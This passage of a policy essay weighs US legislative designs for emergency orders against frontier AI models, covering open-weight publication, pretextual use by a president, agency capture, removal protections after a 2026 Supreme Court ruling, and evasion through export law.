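The remaining option is to act before publication. Rasser's 30-day period would give testers a chance to find the problem, whereas OpenAI's blueprint would let the developer publish over their objections. ARI's emergency order would lapse if the court missed its deadline, and the developer could then publish at once. The government could return the next week with better evidence against a hosted model, but that would be too late to stop the spread of published weights.

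A statute could deal with this by keeping an order against publishing weights in force until the court rules, and by giving the court a firm deadline of perhaps 30 days. Developers would fairly object that a slow judge could delay them, but they would lose about a month, and weights can't be recalled once they are published.

The Center for American Progress would also apply its safeguards for developers to orders against open-weight models. Lehane warns against letting frontier safety rules turn into a policy on open weights, since most open models compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier. A high threshold for capability would exempt those models. None of these designs, including the threshold, would reach Chinese open models.

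### The same test with a president acting in bad faith

Suppose the president wants to punish a developer for criticising the administration, and an aide finds an ordinary jailbreak to use as a pretext. Under Rasser's design, the White House could press the agency to treat the jailbreak as an acute threat. The agency would need independent validation, but it would also accredit the evaluators, so a compliant agency head might find a friendly evaluator. The company could be offline for 30 days before the agency had to give it a written determination.

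ARI's requirement to go to court would bring the evidence before a judge within days, and an ordinary jailbreak would look like weak evidence. But a president could avoid the judge by issuing a new order every Friday and letting it lapse every Monday, keeping the model offline three days out of seven. Congress could prevent this by banning repeat orders based on the same evidence.

Anthropic's list of violations leaves less room for a pretext, but still some. One violation is that the evaluator wasn't qualified enough, and Anthropic suggests the agency might judge this just by reviewing the evaluator's qualifications. A hostile official could then reject an evaluator who had cleared the model. If the agency had to sue for a remedy, a judge could at least ask why it had accepted the same evaluator for a competitor.

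Under OpenAI's blueprint, the president couldn't use the testers to block anything. The White House would probably turn to export law instead, as it did in June, so a weak new statute might not protect a developer any better than current law does.

### Could the industry capture the agency?

Rasser replies that the risk of capture in a statutory agency would be "strictly less" than under the informal system that produced the June shutdown. This claim is too strong, because an industry that shapes an agency's tests can win every decision for years, whereas an executive with direct access to a minister can win one decision at a time.

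The designs include several precautions. Rasser would fund the agency through Congress instead of industry fees, restrict staff from moving straight to companies they had reviewed, and have several evaluators compete. ARI would start with government examiners and add private ones only when enough good ones existed. Developers would pay the private examiners through a fund the regulator controlled. Those examiners would have to rotate, and none could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer.

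Khan worries more about how the agency measures danger. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its methods with the companies it tests, using measurements those companies supply. Whoever defines the test for a dangerous ability largely decides which models count as dangerous, whatever the statute provides. CAISI still has to work with the companies because it needs their expertise. Khan proposes publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them and leaving the final wording to the government.

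Khan also doubts that the government needs a private testing industry while the country has only about five frontier developers. Government staff could test that few companies themselves, so no developer would pay its own examiner. The Federation of American Scientists suggests a middle course: the Defense Department would choose assessors from research centres the federal government already funds. These centres know how to handle secrets and don't depend on AI companies for income. But they do depend on the government for it, which would be a drawback if the president were the problem.

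### Could the president fire its leaders?

Congress used to protect some agencies by letting the president remove their leaders only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission without giving such a reason, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026, the day before Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic, the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed these protections.

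The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the justices did not fully define executive power. But they held that an agency exercises it when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. An agency that orders a company to withdraw a model plainly exercises executive power. Rasser's proposal, published more than three weeks after the ruling, still relies on fixed, staggered terms to protect the agency's leaders. Congress can still write such terms into law, but a president could almost certainly end them early.

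The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve in *Trump v. Cook*, which it decided 5–4 the same day. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that the exception depends on a tradition of independent monetary policy going back to the country's first national banks. A new AI agency would have no such history.

Congress could also separate the people who test models from the people who issue orders. The Court left room for bodies that exercise no executive power, so testers who only published findings might keep their protection. OpenAI's powerless evaluator would therefore be the easiest to make independent. The protection would be less certain if officials needed the testers' finding before they could act, because a court might then treat the finding as part of the order.

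Congress could also put a commission in charge and require a large majority for any order. If three of its five members came from the president's party, requiring four votes would give the other party a veto. The president could fire the other two members, but the remaining three could not issue an order. This would protect developers well against a president acting in bad faith. But a president who had fired the opposition members, or a Senate that refused to confirm new ones, could leave the country with no way to stop a dangerous model.

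Judges offer better protection because a president can't fire them. If the law sends the government to court within days, less depends on whether the agency is independent, which is a strong reason to prefer ARI's approach to Rasser's on this point. The ruling also makes an expiry date more valuable. Justice Neil Gorsuch warned that Congress might need a veto-proof majority to take power back from these agencies, since presidents would be unlikely to sign a bill giving it up. If the power expires automatically, the president needs Congress to renew it.

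### Could officials use an older law instead?

A careful new statute would achieve little if Commerce could send another letter under export law. Cato observes that an administration that wants to retaliate needs only a legal tool to invoke, and mentions export controls and the Pentagon's supply-chain label. The FRONTIER Act bans the use of other laws, but whether the ban applies depends on the reason officials give.

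The Center for American Progress has a better proposal, which would apply disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override to any restriction on a model "regardless of the authority used". The safeguards would then depend on what an order does, so officials couldn't escape them by changing their stated reason. Lutnick could still have used export law in June, but he would have had to disclose the order and defend it in court. Congress would have to override the part of export law that now prevents most court review, and it should do so expressly because judges may hesitate to infer that it meant to.

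The rule would need exceptions, because the Treasury shouldn't need a hearing every time it bars a named Russian hacking group from buying American software. Congress could exempt orders against named foreign users or the listed military-intelligence services, while applying the rule to any order that removes a model from Americans or from foreigners in general. Officials might respond by listing thousands of names, so the exemption would need a limit too.

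Informal requests are harder to cover. A law could require officials to put any request to delay a launch in writing and send a copy to the congressional committees within a few days. Such a law would have produced a record of the White House's request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6. Officials could still telephone, and a company that wanted a quick approval might not report the call. Protecting employees who report such calls and penalizing officials who make them would help.
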